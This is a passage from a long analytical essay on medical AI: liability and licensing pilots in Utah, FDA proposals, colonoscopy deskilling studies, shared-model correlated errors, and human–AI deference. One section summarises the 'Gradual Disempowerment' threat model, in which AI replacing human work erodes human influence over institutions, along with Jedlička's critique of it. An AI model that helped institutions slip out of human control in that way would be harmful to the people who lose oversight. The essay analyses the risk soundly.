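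Insurance can also push blame back towards the doctor. In the article's example, an AI scribe invents a note and the patient dies after a misdiagnosis. If the doctor read the note and missed the error, her malpractice policy should pay. If the note triggered an order without human involvement, cover is less certain. A patient's lawyer who wants the insurer to pay therefore has a reason to present the error as the doctor's.

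In May 2026, Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed in the medical journal *JAMA* that AI that acts autonomously should be licensed. A licence could limit a system to tasks it has passed tests on and name a company that answers for its decisions, and a regulator could suspend the licence. Licensing would suit such software better than the exemption for decision support, which assumes that a doctor reviews the advice.

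Licensing software is harder than licensing people. A developer can replace a model overnight, so the version in use may not be the one that was examined. Suspending a widely used system could also interrupt care for everyone who depends on it, rather than just one doctor's patients. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, thinks AI practising on its own should have to meet very high standards and doubts that it can, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

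### Utah's prescription programme

Utah is already testing something close to a licence. Since January 2026 it has let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. A doctor must already have prescribed the drug, and the scheme excludes opioids, other controlled drugs and injections. ICT&health's *AI schrijft zelfstandig herhaalmedicatie voor* reports that doctors must review the first 250 decisions in each drug category before the AI may act alone in it. The company logs every decision and reports it to the state.

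State and federal laws do not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions. Utah waived its requirements for a programme that uses AI to refill them, and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The state's medical licensing board, which nobody had consulted, wanted the programme halted. Utah kept it but removed two drugs from it.

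The early results come from the phase in which doctors still approve every renewal. According to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other cases it wanted more information, such as a laboratory test, and doctors thought this too cautious 31% of the time. For every 100 requests, that works out as follows:

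| AI's output | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew the prescription | 66 | 6 | 72 |
| Get more information first | 19 | 9 | 28 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Agreement in nine cases out of ten is a weak basis for removing the doctor. If the reviews ended and the AI continued as before, about six patients in 100 would get a renewal that a doctor would not have approved. Not all of them would be harmed, since doctors also disagree with one another about renewals. But the doctors judged the requests while reviewing the AI's recommendations, so some of their agreement may have been deference, in which case the true figure would be higher. The number of cases was also limited, and nobody appears to have followed the patients to see who was right.

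In October 2026 Utah approved three more pilots. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes the legal method, an agreement in which the state promises not to enforce certain licensing laws against a company during the test. The agreement lets the company operate but doesn't determine who compensates an injured patient. Doctronic said at its launch that it had malpractice insurance covering its AI, so some insurers will cover an AI that performs a narrow task.

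One of the new companies, Nolla Health, uses AI to prescribe eight acne creams and gels. A physician reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out and the next 400 patients' within about a week afterwards. After that, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions each month. HealthDay reports that every prescription will carry a clinician's name, although no person writes it. For most patients in the last phase, no clinician will even look at the prescription. This seems a clear case of a moral crumple zone, even if acne cream seldom does serious harm. Nolla did meet the licensing board before it started, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

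Utah's officials defend the pilots as a way to improve access to care. Dan Liljenquist of Intermountain Health, which has agreed to test AI tools with the state, expects up to 40% of today's providers to have retired by 2035, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). Without the pilots, a patient who cannot get an appointment may stop taking a drug he needs, and nobody has to answer for that harm.

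### Treating software like a trainee doctor

The FDA is considering an approach that resembles Utah's. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, including language models. The paper proposes judging a device's risk on two scales, how much harm a wrong output could do and how independently the device acts. The second scale runs from giving information, such as a risk score, to prescribing drugs, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026).

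The FDA would then test a device's competence much as doctors are tested when they qualify. Examiners test a trainee doctor's knowledge and reasoning, and seniors watch her work, but nobody tests her on every case she may meet. For a device, the equivalents would be benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. It would then rely more on hospitals' records and their willingness to report errors.

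None of this is policy yet. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026) notes that the approach would almost certainly need new legislation, and that the FDA's paper mentions clinical decision support only in a footnote. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two scales but warns that badly calibrated rules could delay useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber also wants the FDA to exclude software that the law does not define as a device, which would preserve the exemption for tools that doctors can check.

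The scale of independence has a weakness if the FDA places each device according to its design. The enoxaparin tool would rank low because it only advises and a doctor signs the order. But if doctors accept nearly everything it recommends, the tool in practice determines the dose. A regulator could check this by measuring how often doctors catch the tool's errors once it is in use, and move the tool up the scale if they rarely do.

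## How lost skills and shared tools make deference hard to reverse

Doctors who let software find brain bleeds or precancerous growths get less practice at finding them, and may then notice fewer of the software's mistakes. This gives them more reason to rely on it, so they practise even less. A regulator that measures how often doctors catch a tool's errors may therefore get a different result five years later, even if the tool has not changed. If a hospital later wanted to stop using the software, its staff might no longer do the work as well as they once did.

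### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this loop in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), long before hospitals had such tools. In the industrial plants and aircraft she wrote about, engineers automated most of the work because they thought human operators were unreliable, then left the operators to watch the computer and take over when it failed.

An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots in one direction and then the other. Skills like this fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a computer run the plant may have become a novice again. She also has to take over when something has gone wrong, and the job then demands more skill than usual.

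Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge mentioned a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

Even a highly motivated operator cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Requiring her to keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than she does, she has no good way to judge which of its decisions to accept, a task Bainbridge called impossible.

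Her last irony was that operators of the most successful systems may need the most training. Suppose a doctor handles 2,000 cases a year. If her software needs correcting in one case in 20, she practises correcting it 100 times a year, but if it needs correcting in one case in 1,000, she practises only twice.

Unlike a plant operator, a radiologist who forms her own opinion of each scan before looking at the software's result still practises on every case. The loop is a danger mainly when the software's answer replaces her own search.

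### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence that medical AI erodes skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Detection software marks suspected growths on the live video.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then, as part of a trial, used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged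 almost 28 years of experience.

| Period | Software | Examinations | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| After introduction | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After introduction | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the doctors' detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the difference remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a 6% drop, but the rate fell by about a fifth of its original level.

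A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the software from other changes at the same time. One large change was that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who suggests the doctors may have had less time or been more tired. The new patients may also have differed from the earlier ones in ways that age and sex do not capture.

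The detection rate in examinations with AI is another reason for caution. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points, yet the Polish doctors found slightly fewer adenomas with AI than they had before they began using it. The difference could be due to chance. Workload or a different mix of patients could also have lowered detection both with and without AI, but so could doctors becoming less watchful.

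Detection fell at all four centres, but most at the two that had started with the highest rates. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that part of this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high rates to be followed by more typical ones.

Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may only have changed their habits. An earlier experiment, which Budzyń and colleagues cite, found that people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they had AI to help. If only habits have changed, deference is easier to reverse, because doctors can start searching carefully again right away without having to relearn the skill.

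If the Polish effect is real, trials may overstate what AI adds. After the software arrived, AI appeared to raise detection by 2.9 points compared with days without it, but detection with AI was still 3.1 points lower than before the software arrived.

### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. A polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma.

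| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors showed a statistically significant improvement with AI. Once the software was gone, neither group was detectably better or worse than at the start. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. A modest loss is still possible, but a loss as large as the one in Poland, where the odds ratio was 0.69, looks unlikely.

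Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the Polish study, suggest that the results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Relying on the software may make doctors less attentive, but the effect may fade once they no longer expect its help.

A Japanese study makes that explanation less convincing. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed one centre from 2021 to 2023, where half the examination rooms had the software. The doctors worked both with and without AI throughout, much as in Poland, but they did not get worse at detecting adenomas without it. However, they may have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could hide a loss of skill. The Norwegian study has the same problem, especially for the inexperienced group. In *Reply to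 Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's team wrote that studies of deskilling differ too much to support definitive conclusions.

These studies give little reason to think that experienced doctors soon lose the ability to find polyps. They may search less carefully while they are used to having help, but only the Polish study suggests this, and the researchers who ran it have since described it as hypothesis-generating. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the October 2026 review, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI.

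Many professionals fear a greater loss of skill than anyone has measured. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at hospitals for US veterans. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at facilities that received AI software and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. Some of the doctors surveyed worried about over-reliance and the training of new colleagues, but the study did not test how well anyone worked once the software was taken away. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 666 people in which heavier users of AI rated their own critical thinking lower, but this may be because people who think less critically use AI more.

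### Trainees who may never learn

An experienced doctor who becomes careless still has a skill to recover, but a trainee who learns with the software running may never acquire it. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, two gastroenterologists who wrote to the journal about the Polish study, fear that trainees will look for the software's marks instead of polyps. Calafiore describes an editorial warning that AI could be a crutch that hides a trainee's weaknesses until someone takes it away.

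So far, researchers have mostly measured how trainees perform while using AI. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combines five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and finds that these doctors detect more adenomas with AI. It calls how AI affects their unaided work after training the priority question for future research.

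Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, did examine later work. They compared endoscopists trained with AI to others trained conventionally, and reported that AI training improved the quality of later colonoscopies. But the study included only six doctors, so one or two gifted trainees could have produced the difference. The Norwegian study offers limited reassurance here, because even its inexperienced doctors had already performed at least 100 colonoscopies.

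Software could plausibly help or harm a learner, depending on when it responds. If it marks a polyp that she has just passed over, she learns something about her own search, but if it marks every polyp before she has had time to look, she never finds out which ones she would have missed.

Some trainees may not get the chance to learn at all. Bengio and colleagues cite studies that found falling demand for young workers in occupations exposed to AI, although studies in Denmark and the United States found no effect on total employment. In the UK, hiring slowed at the firms most exposed, particularly for junior positions. Junior lawyers have traditionally learned by doing research and first drafts, which AI can now do. A firm that stops hiring them saves money at once and may hope to recruit experienced lawyers from competitors later. If its competitors do the same, in 15 years there will be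 fewer senior lawyers able to check what the AI has written.

### When it is right to let a skill go

Professions have always abandoned skills. Doctors once tasted urine to detect the sugar that indicates diabetes. Nobody wants them to start again, because a laboratory test is more accurate and nearly always available.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the Polish study, interpret its result in this spirit. They call the change "skill reallocation" and compare it to what happened with calculators and autopilots. An endoscopist who spends less effort searching each frame of video can take more care to bring the whole bowel wall into view. The software cannot do that for her, because it can mark only what the camera shows. In their view, reallocation becomes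 unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the human abilities they need when the automation is absent, degraded or misleading.

If the software stops working, a hospital can postpone a routine colonoscopy but not the reading of a head scan for a patient who may have a brain bleed. Misleading output is more dangerous than an outage because nothing prompts anyone to step in, so at least some doctors must remain able to find what the software misses.

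Autopilots are a less reassuring comparison than calculators. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two of his co-authors cite evidence that automation has weakened airline pilots' manual skills. The crew of Air France Flight 447 had to fly by hand with little warning. Some institutions have brought back skills they had dropped. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, partly because an enemy could disrupt satellite navigation.

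It is reasonable to let a skill go when the tool is dependable for the people it serves and there is a fallback for when it fails, such as a specialist who has kept in practice, another tool or enough time to wait. Without a fallback, even a dependable tool's rare failures may be disastrous. Some people argue that deskilling strengthens the case for using AI alone, since a doctor who can no longer catch errors adds little by reviewing the output.

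### When a second opinion comes from the same model

A second tool or doctor is a useful fallback only if it or they tend to fail on different cases from the first. Suppose two reviewers examine scans of the same 1,000 patients with cancer, and each misses 10%. If their errors are independent, the second reviewer misses 10% of the 100 patients the first one missed, so together they miss 10 patients, or 1%.

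Now suppose both reviewers follow the same AI model, which also misses 100 of the cancers. They accept everything it finds, and each notices only 5 of the 100 it misses. If they notice these independently, both will miss the same 90 or so cancers (100 × 0.95 × 0.95).

| | Missed by each reviewer | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| Independent reviewers | 100 | 10 |
| Reviewers who follow one model | 95 | About 90 |

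Each reviewer now performs slightly better, but as a pair they miss nine times as many patients. A hospital that tracked only individual accuracy would record an improvement.

More generally, if each reviewer misses a share *m* of cases and *r* is the correlation between their errors, the share that both miss is

*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*).

With *m* at 10%, this gives 1% when *r* is 0, 5.5% when *r* is 0.5 and 10% when *r* is 1.

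Human reviewers are not fully independent even without AI, because some abnormalities are hard for anyone to see. In the Stockholm study of head scans, the first reader missed 24 of 176 bleeds. If a second reader had independently missed the same share, the two would have missed about three of the same bleeds, but Järlevi and colleagues found at least eight that two radiologists had both missed. Sharing a model therefore raises the risk of a shared miss by less in practice than a comparison of 1% with 10% suggests.

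It is unclear how much less, but professionals already share tools on a large scale. So many doctors use OpenEvidence that one who asks a colleague for a second opinion may hear the same tool's answer twice. A patient who travels to another hospital may find the same software in use there. In Science Media Centre Spain's collection of reactions, the computer scientist Allan Tucker worries that a biased AI could make its mistakes "at a massive scale if left unsupervised".

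A developer who finds a fault in a shared tool can correct it for every user, which is much easier than retraining thousands of doctors. But users have to install the correction, and many were slow to replace the first version of Epic's sepsis model.

A shared mistake can also outlast the model that made it. Developers often train medical AI on doctors' past decisions. If the doctors were deferring to an earlier model, the records include its errors as correct answers, and the next model will learn them.

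### From local choices to gradual disempowerment

A hospital that trains fewer radiologists because software reads scans well may be making a sensible choice for itself. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that many such choices could add up to a permanent loss of human influence over society. Their argument doesn't depend on an AI that seeks power, or on machines suddenly outwitting people, as most warnings about AI taking control describe.

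It starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they cannot function without them. People influence these systems openly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also by doing the work, as Centrelink's caseworkers did when they checked debts before Robodebt. A government that depends on taxpayers, soldiers and officials has to keep enough of them willing to cooperate. If AI did most of the work, that pressure would weaken, and institutions could drift away from what people want. The drift could also spread if, for example, a company that grew rich by replacing its staff used the money to lobby for laws that let it replace more. Eventually, people might have too little influence to secure even their basic needs.

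Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change, because organisations that insist on close human oversight will be slower and more expensive. They also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people and firms stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to take it over. If a medical student avoids radiology for this reason, there will be one fewer person to check the software, even if her prediction is wrong.

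Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might not be able to stop this even if they noticed it. For example, people would try to use the state to protect their economic position while companies were using their growing wealth to influence the state.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, finds this scenario too pessimistic about politics because it treats technology as the force that drives society and includes feedback that worsens the danger but none that limits it. He expects organised resistance and serious social conflict, perhaps before very powerful AI exists, because people act on what they believe is coming, just as a bank can fail merely because its customers expect it to. Trends in the use of AI could therefore stall or reverse.

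Jedlička makes a good case that people will resist, and the history of automated decisions in professional work gives it some support. Poland abolished its profiling of the unemployed, Australia's government gave up Robodebt in court, and several US states have restricted how insurers use software to refuse care. But Jedlička doesn't show that people will resist in time, and resistance can be slow or fail. Robodebt ran for about four years before the government gave it up, and Medicare has kept its sepsis measure despite the objections of professional bodies.

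Licensing is another obstacle to the scenario. A hospital cannot undercut its competitors by doing without doctors while the law allows only doctors to make medical decisions. But a state can waive such laws, as Utah has in its pilot programs, and even where they remain in force, a doctor can keep signing decisions long after she has stopped making them.

The colonoscopy studies are evidence that doctors can lose skills, not that humanity is losing power, which would be a far larger change. The share of US national income that goes to workers would be a better sign of that change. Kulveit and colleagues put it at about 60% for more than a century. If AI were making people economically unnecessary, that share should fall and stay low.

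Deskilling bears on Jedlička's reply because people resist a bad system only if they can tell it is bad. Centrelink's staff had investigated such debts themselves for years, so they recognised Robodebt's errors. Someone hired after the computer took over would have found those errors much harder to see.

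## Whether professionals should defer to a more accurate machine

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared the predictions of trained clinicians with those of simple formulas, on questions such as whether a prisoner would break parole, a student would pass a course or a patient would recover from psychosis. In all but one, the formula did at least as well as the clinicians. The formulas were often no more than a few facts added up with fixed weights.

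William Grove and colleagues repeated the comparison between formulas and clinicians across 136 studies in *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). The formulas were clearly more accurate in nearly half of the studies and the clinicians in only eight. In the rest, they did about equally well. Experience did not close the gap, and clinicians did relatively worse when they had information from an interview. One likely reason for the formulas' advantage is that a formula always produces the same result from the same facts, while a clinician may weigh a fact differently from one day to the next.

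If a tool is more accurate than the professional who uses it, her clients may be better off if she always follows it. But Meehl described a case in which a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then his doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, so a sensible person would ignore its prediction. Adam Hart, the nurse in Nevada, may have faced a similar case when he refused to give fluids after a sepsis alert because the patient had a dialysis catheter.

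A broken leg, Paul Meehl's example of a good reason to override a formula, is rare, easy to verify and almost decisive. Most reasons are weaker, such as an impression that a prisoner is sincere. In 1989 Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust reviewed the research on clinicians who saw a formula's prediction and were free to depart from it. The clinicians made too many exceptions, and would have been right more often if they had always followed it.

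### When overriding improves on the machine

How good a professional's overrides have to be depends on how accurate the machine is. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the machine is right, *u* the chance that she spoils a right answer, and *c* the chance that she ends up right when the machine is wrong. Their joint accuracy is then

*a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

The machine alone is right in a share *a* of cases. She improves on it only if she corrects more answers than she spoils, which means that (1 − *a*)*c* must exceed *au*. Rearranged, the condition is

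*c*/*u* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

| Machine's accuracy | *c*/*u* must exceed | Right answers she can afford to spoil if she corrects half the wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 21% |
| 90% | 9 | 5.6% |
| 98% | 49 | 1% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 0.05% |

A professional who spoils 5% of a tool's right answers and corrects 40% of its wrong ones raises accuracy from 80% to 84% when the tool is right 80% of the time. If she behaves the same way with a tool that is right 90% of the time, accuracy falls to 89.5%, and her clients would do slightly better without her overrides. She is no worse at her job, but the better tool leaves her fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to spoil.

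Some professionals pass the test easily. The Moscow radiologists corrected all of their software's errors and changed about 0.5% of its right answers to wrong ones. The first rate was about 190 times the second, and about 9 times would have been enough. Even if the study overstated their performance, they had a wide margin.

The formula weights all mistakes equally. If correcting an error does *w* times as much good as spoiling a right answer does harm, the required ratio becomes *a*/((1 − *a*)*w*). With a tool that is right 90% of the time and a *w* of 10, it falls from 9 to 0.9. A radiologist who catches bleeds the tool misses but causes some needless scans may therefore be worth having even if she lowers overall accuracy.

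### The argument for AI alone

Ezekiel Emanuel, a doctor and bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, said in an interview (Southwick, 2026, *Ezekiel Emanuel*) that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it can also introduce errors. He added that the better the AI gets, the more likely their corrections are to be mistakes.

In August 2026 Emanuel published an essay in *JAMA* with Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow at the same university, and the investors Vinod and Neal Khosla. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* argues that generative AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. It predicts that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors at a task, a doctor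 who checks its work will probably make the results worse. It also predicts that autonomous AI will be ready for "some, maybe many" kinds of clinical work by 2030.

The essay draws on a review of articles published since January 2024. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes several of the studies it cites. In 159 simulated consultations, expert physicians approved of how Google's AMIE system drew out the patient's complaint 97% of the time, compared with 50% for doctors. OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 doctors did so in 15.9% of a subset of those cases. On 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system made the correct diagnosis about four times as often as doctors did, but those doctors could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet, as they could in a hospital.

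A 2023 insulin trial is more persuasive because it involved real patients. People with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their dose with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 under standard care. The task is narrow, and the patient's blood sugar soon shows whether the dose was right. In 2025 the FDA cleared a product called UpDoc for this purpose, according to Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*. Clinicians set the targets and limits, and the software gives the patient instructions within them.

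The best evidence on diagnosis comes from Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, which *Science* published in 2026. They gave a model from OpenAI's o1 series the records of real patients at a Boston emergency department, exactly as staff had written them. Two experienced doctors worked from the same records, and two others scored all the diagnoses without knowing which came from the AI. In the published version, the model gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one for 67% of the 76 patients at triage, when staff know least about the patient. The two doctors did so for 55% and 50%, according to Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?*.

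In the earlier version, which had 79 patients, the model's lead had shrunk by the time patients were admitted, when it scored 79.7% and the better doctor scored 75.9%. Two doctors are also a small sample of the profession. But o1 dates from 2024, so the study probably understates what current models can do.

Brodeur and colleagues also compared the o1 model's median scores with those from two earlier studies in which doctors, some of them using GPT-4, worked through written cases.

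| Cases | Doctors without AI | Doctors with GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone | o1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six on diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% | 97% |
| Five on managing patients | 34% | 41% | 42% | 86% |

Doctors who could consult GPT-4 did hardly better at diagnosis than those who could not, and much worse than GPT-4 alone. The *JAMA* essay predicts this pattern, although the result comes from only six cases. Practice with GPT-4 might have helped the doctors. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that many participants in such studies had never used an advanced generative AI system.

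Brodeur and colleagues do not think their study supports replacing doctors. KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* quotes Raj Manrai, who worked on the study, saying so. The model read only text, while a doctor in an emergency department also looks at the patient and listens to her breathing. Much of the work there is deciding who needs treatment first and who can go home, which the study did not test.

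Two of the essay's four authors stand to gain if its prediction comes true. Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and in Curai Health, an online clinic that treats patients with AI, and Neal Khosla runs Curai. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* attacked the journal for publishing them on this subject at all. These interests are a good reason to check how the essay selected and described its evidence, but they have little bearing on whether the prediction is right, since other researchers produced most of the evidence. The doctors' associations that reject the prediction also have an interest, because AI would take over their members' work.

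### People and AI together

The essay's claim about doctors who check AI rests mainly on *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). The paper combines 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured how well people and AI did separately and together. At least 20 concerned medicine. Because the results came in different units, the paper expresses each difference in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium.

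People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. The result depended heavily on whether the people or the AI did better alone. When the people did better, the combination beat both, outperforming the people alone by 0.46. When the AI did better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54.

In one set of experiments, similar participants used the same interface for two tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. When identifying birds in pictures, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. When spotting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. By the override formula, participants corrected 17 more of the AI's answers than they spoiled per 100 bird pictures, but spoiled 4 more than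 they corrected per 100 reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI on it.

The comparison with the better of the two is demanding, because a hospital may not know in advance whether its doctors or its software will do better. The experiments also covered few of the ways people and AI might share work. In more than 95% of the systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task.

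The pattern has continued with generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to search for new experiments, read them and extract the results, which came from 420 papers by late October. People with generative AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure comes only from the minority of experiments that also tested the AI alone. Results were better when people and AI divided the work, but those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

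*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* describes a principle sometimes called the fundamental theorem of medical informatics as the claim that a person and a computer together will outperform either alone. The new results contradict that version, but both of these analyses support Charles Friedman's weaker original from 2009, which says that a person with a good information resource does better than the same person without it.

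### Why radiologists gained nothing from a better tool

Vaccaro and colleagues show that people often fail to get the full benefit of a better tool, but not what they do wrong. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023, revised November 2025) tried to find out by asking 227 professional radiologists to estimate how likely patients were to have various chest conditions. For each case, the radiologists saw the X-ray, either alone or with an AI's estimates, the patient's clinical history or both. Agarwal and colleagues scored the answers against the combined opinion of five senior chest radiologists.

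The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the patient's history, which the AI did not have, did improve their accuracy. The AI's estimates helped when the AI was confident or the radiologist was unsure, but did harm when the AI was unsure or the radiologist was confident.

Agarwal and colleagues identify two mistakes the radiologists made. They gave the AI's estimates too little weight relative to their own, whereas experiments with planted errors usually find the opposite bias. They also treated the AI's opinion as independent of theirs, although both were based largely on the same X-ray.

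A professional who treats a machine's report as independent evidence can count the same evidence twice. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a shadow that triples the odds to 3 to 9, a chance of 25%. The AI then reports the same shadow. If she counts its report as new evidence, she triples the odds again and arrives at 50%. She should stay close to 25%, because she has learned almost nothing new.

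In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists did worse in some cases when they saw the AI's estimate. A perfect reasoner would never expect to do worse with more information, because she could ignore it. Agarwal and colleagues also calculated which arrangement would serve patients best, counting the cost of the radiologists' time. For most patients, it was either the AI alone or a radiologist who did not see the AI's estimate. They also found that many more patients would benefit from a radiologist with AI if radiologists learned to combine the AI's estimate with their own judgment correctly, but the experiment does not show whether they can.

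### Two replies, and a trial in Kenya

The American Medical Association rejected the *JAMA* essay's prediction. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reports that John Whyte, the association's chief executive, asked whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. He also doubted that performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine. The same week, the association published a framework that describes human connection, clinical judgement and responsible use of technology as a doctor's lasting duties.

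Neither of Whyte's remarks refutes the essay. Patients' choices today would not show which care is more accurate, and AI could take over diagnosis even if medicine involves much more. His objections to the evidence are stronger. According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, he said that many of the studies were simulations without blinding and that not all of them support the essay. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) likewise finds that most such studies used simulated or tidied-up cases and do not establish that AI is safe or effective with real patients.

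Emanuel and Baker-Butler replied in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), in a newsletter by Robert Wachter, who heads the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco. They point to the study of 461 urgent-care visits in Los Angeles, in which the AI questioned real patients itself. Reviewers rated its treatment recommendations above those of the doctors, who had access to the AI's recommendations.

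But nobody knows how many of those doctors read the AI's advice, and those who didn't read it cannot have made it worse. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* adds that the patients had simple complaints, mostly of the chest or urinary tract, and that the AI's confidence was too low for it to recommend anything in 21% of cases. Withholding uncertain recommendations is a point in the AI's favour, but it also means that someone else had to treat those patients.

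Wachter agrees that AI will often beat doctors when it has a well-prepared set of facts, and that doctors can interfere with it. But he thinks the essay underrates everything else doctors do for patients.

The physician Sumant Ranji questions what the studies measured. Process measures record what doctors do, such as whether they order the right test, and outcome measures record what happens to the patient. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, he says decades of work on the quality of care have shown that process measures can improve without better outcomes for patients. Hospitals worked hard to follow Medicare's sepsis bundle, for example, without clear evidence that it saved lives. Ranji's own example is a trial of the AI tool at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya.

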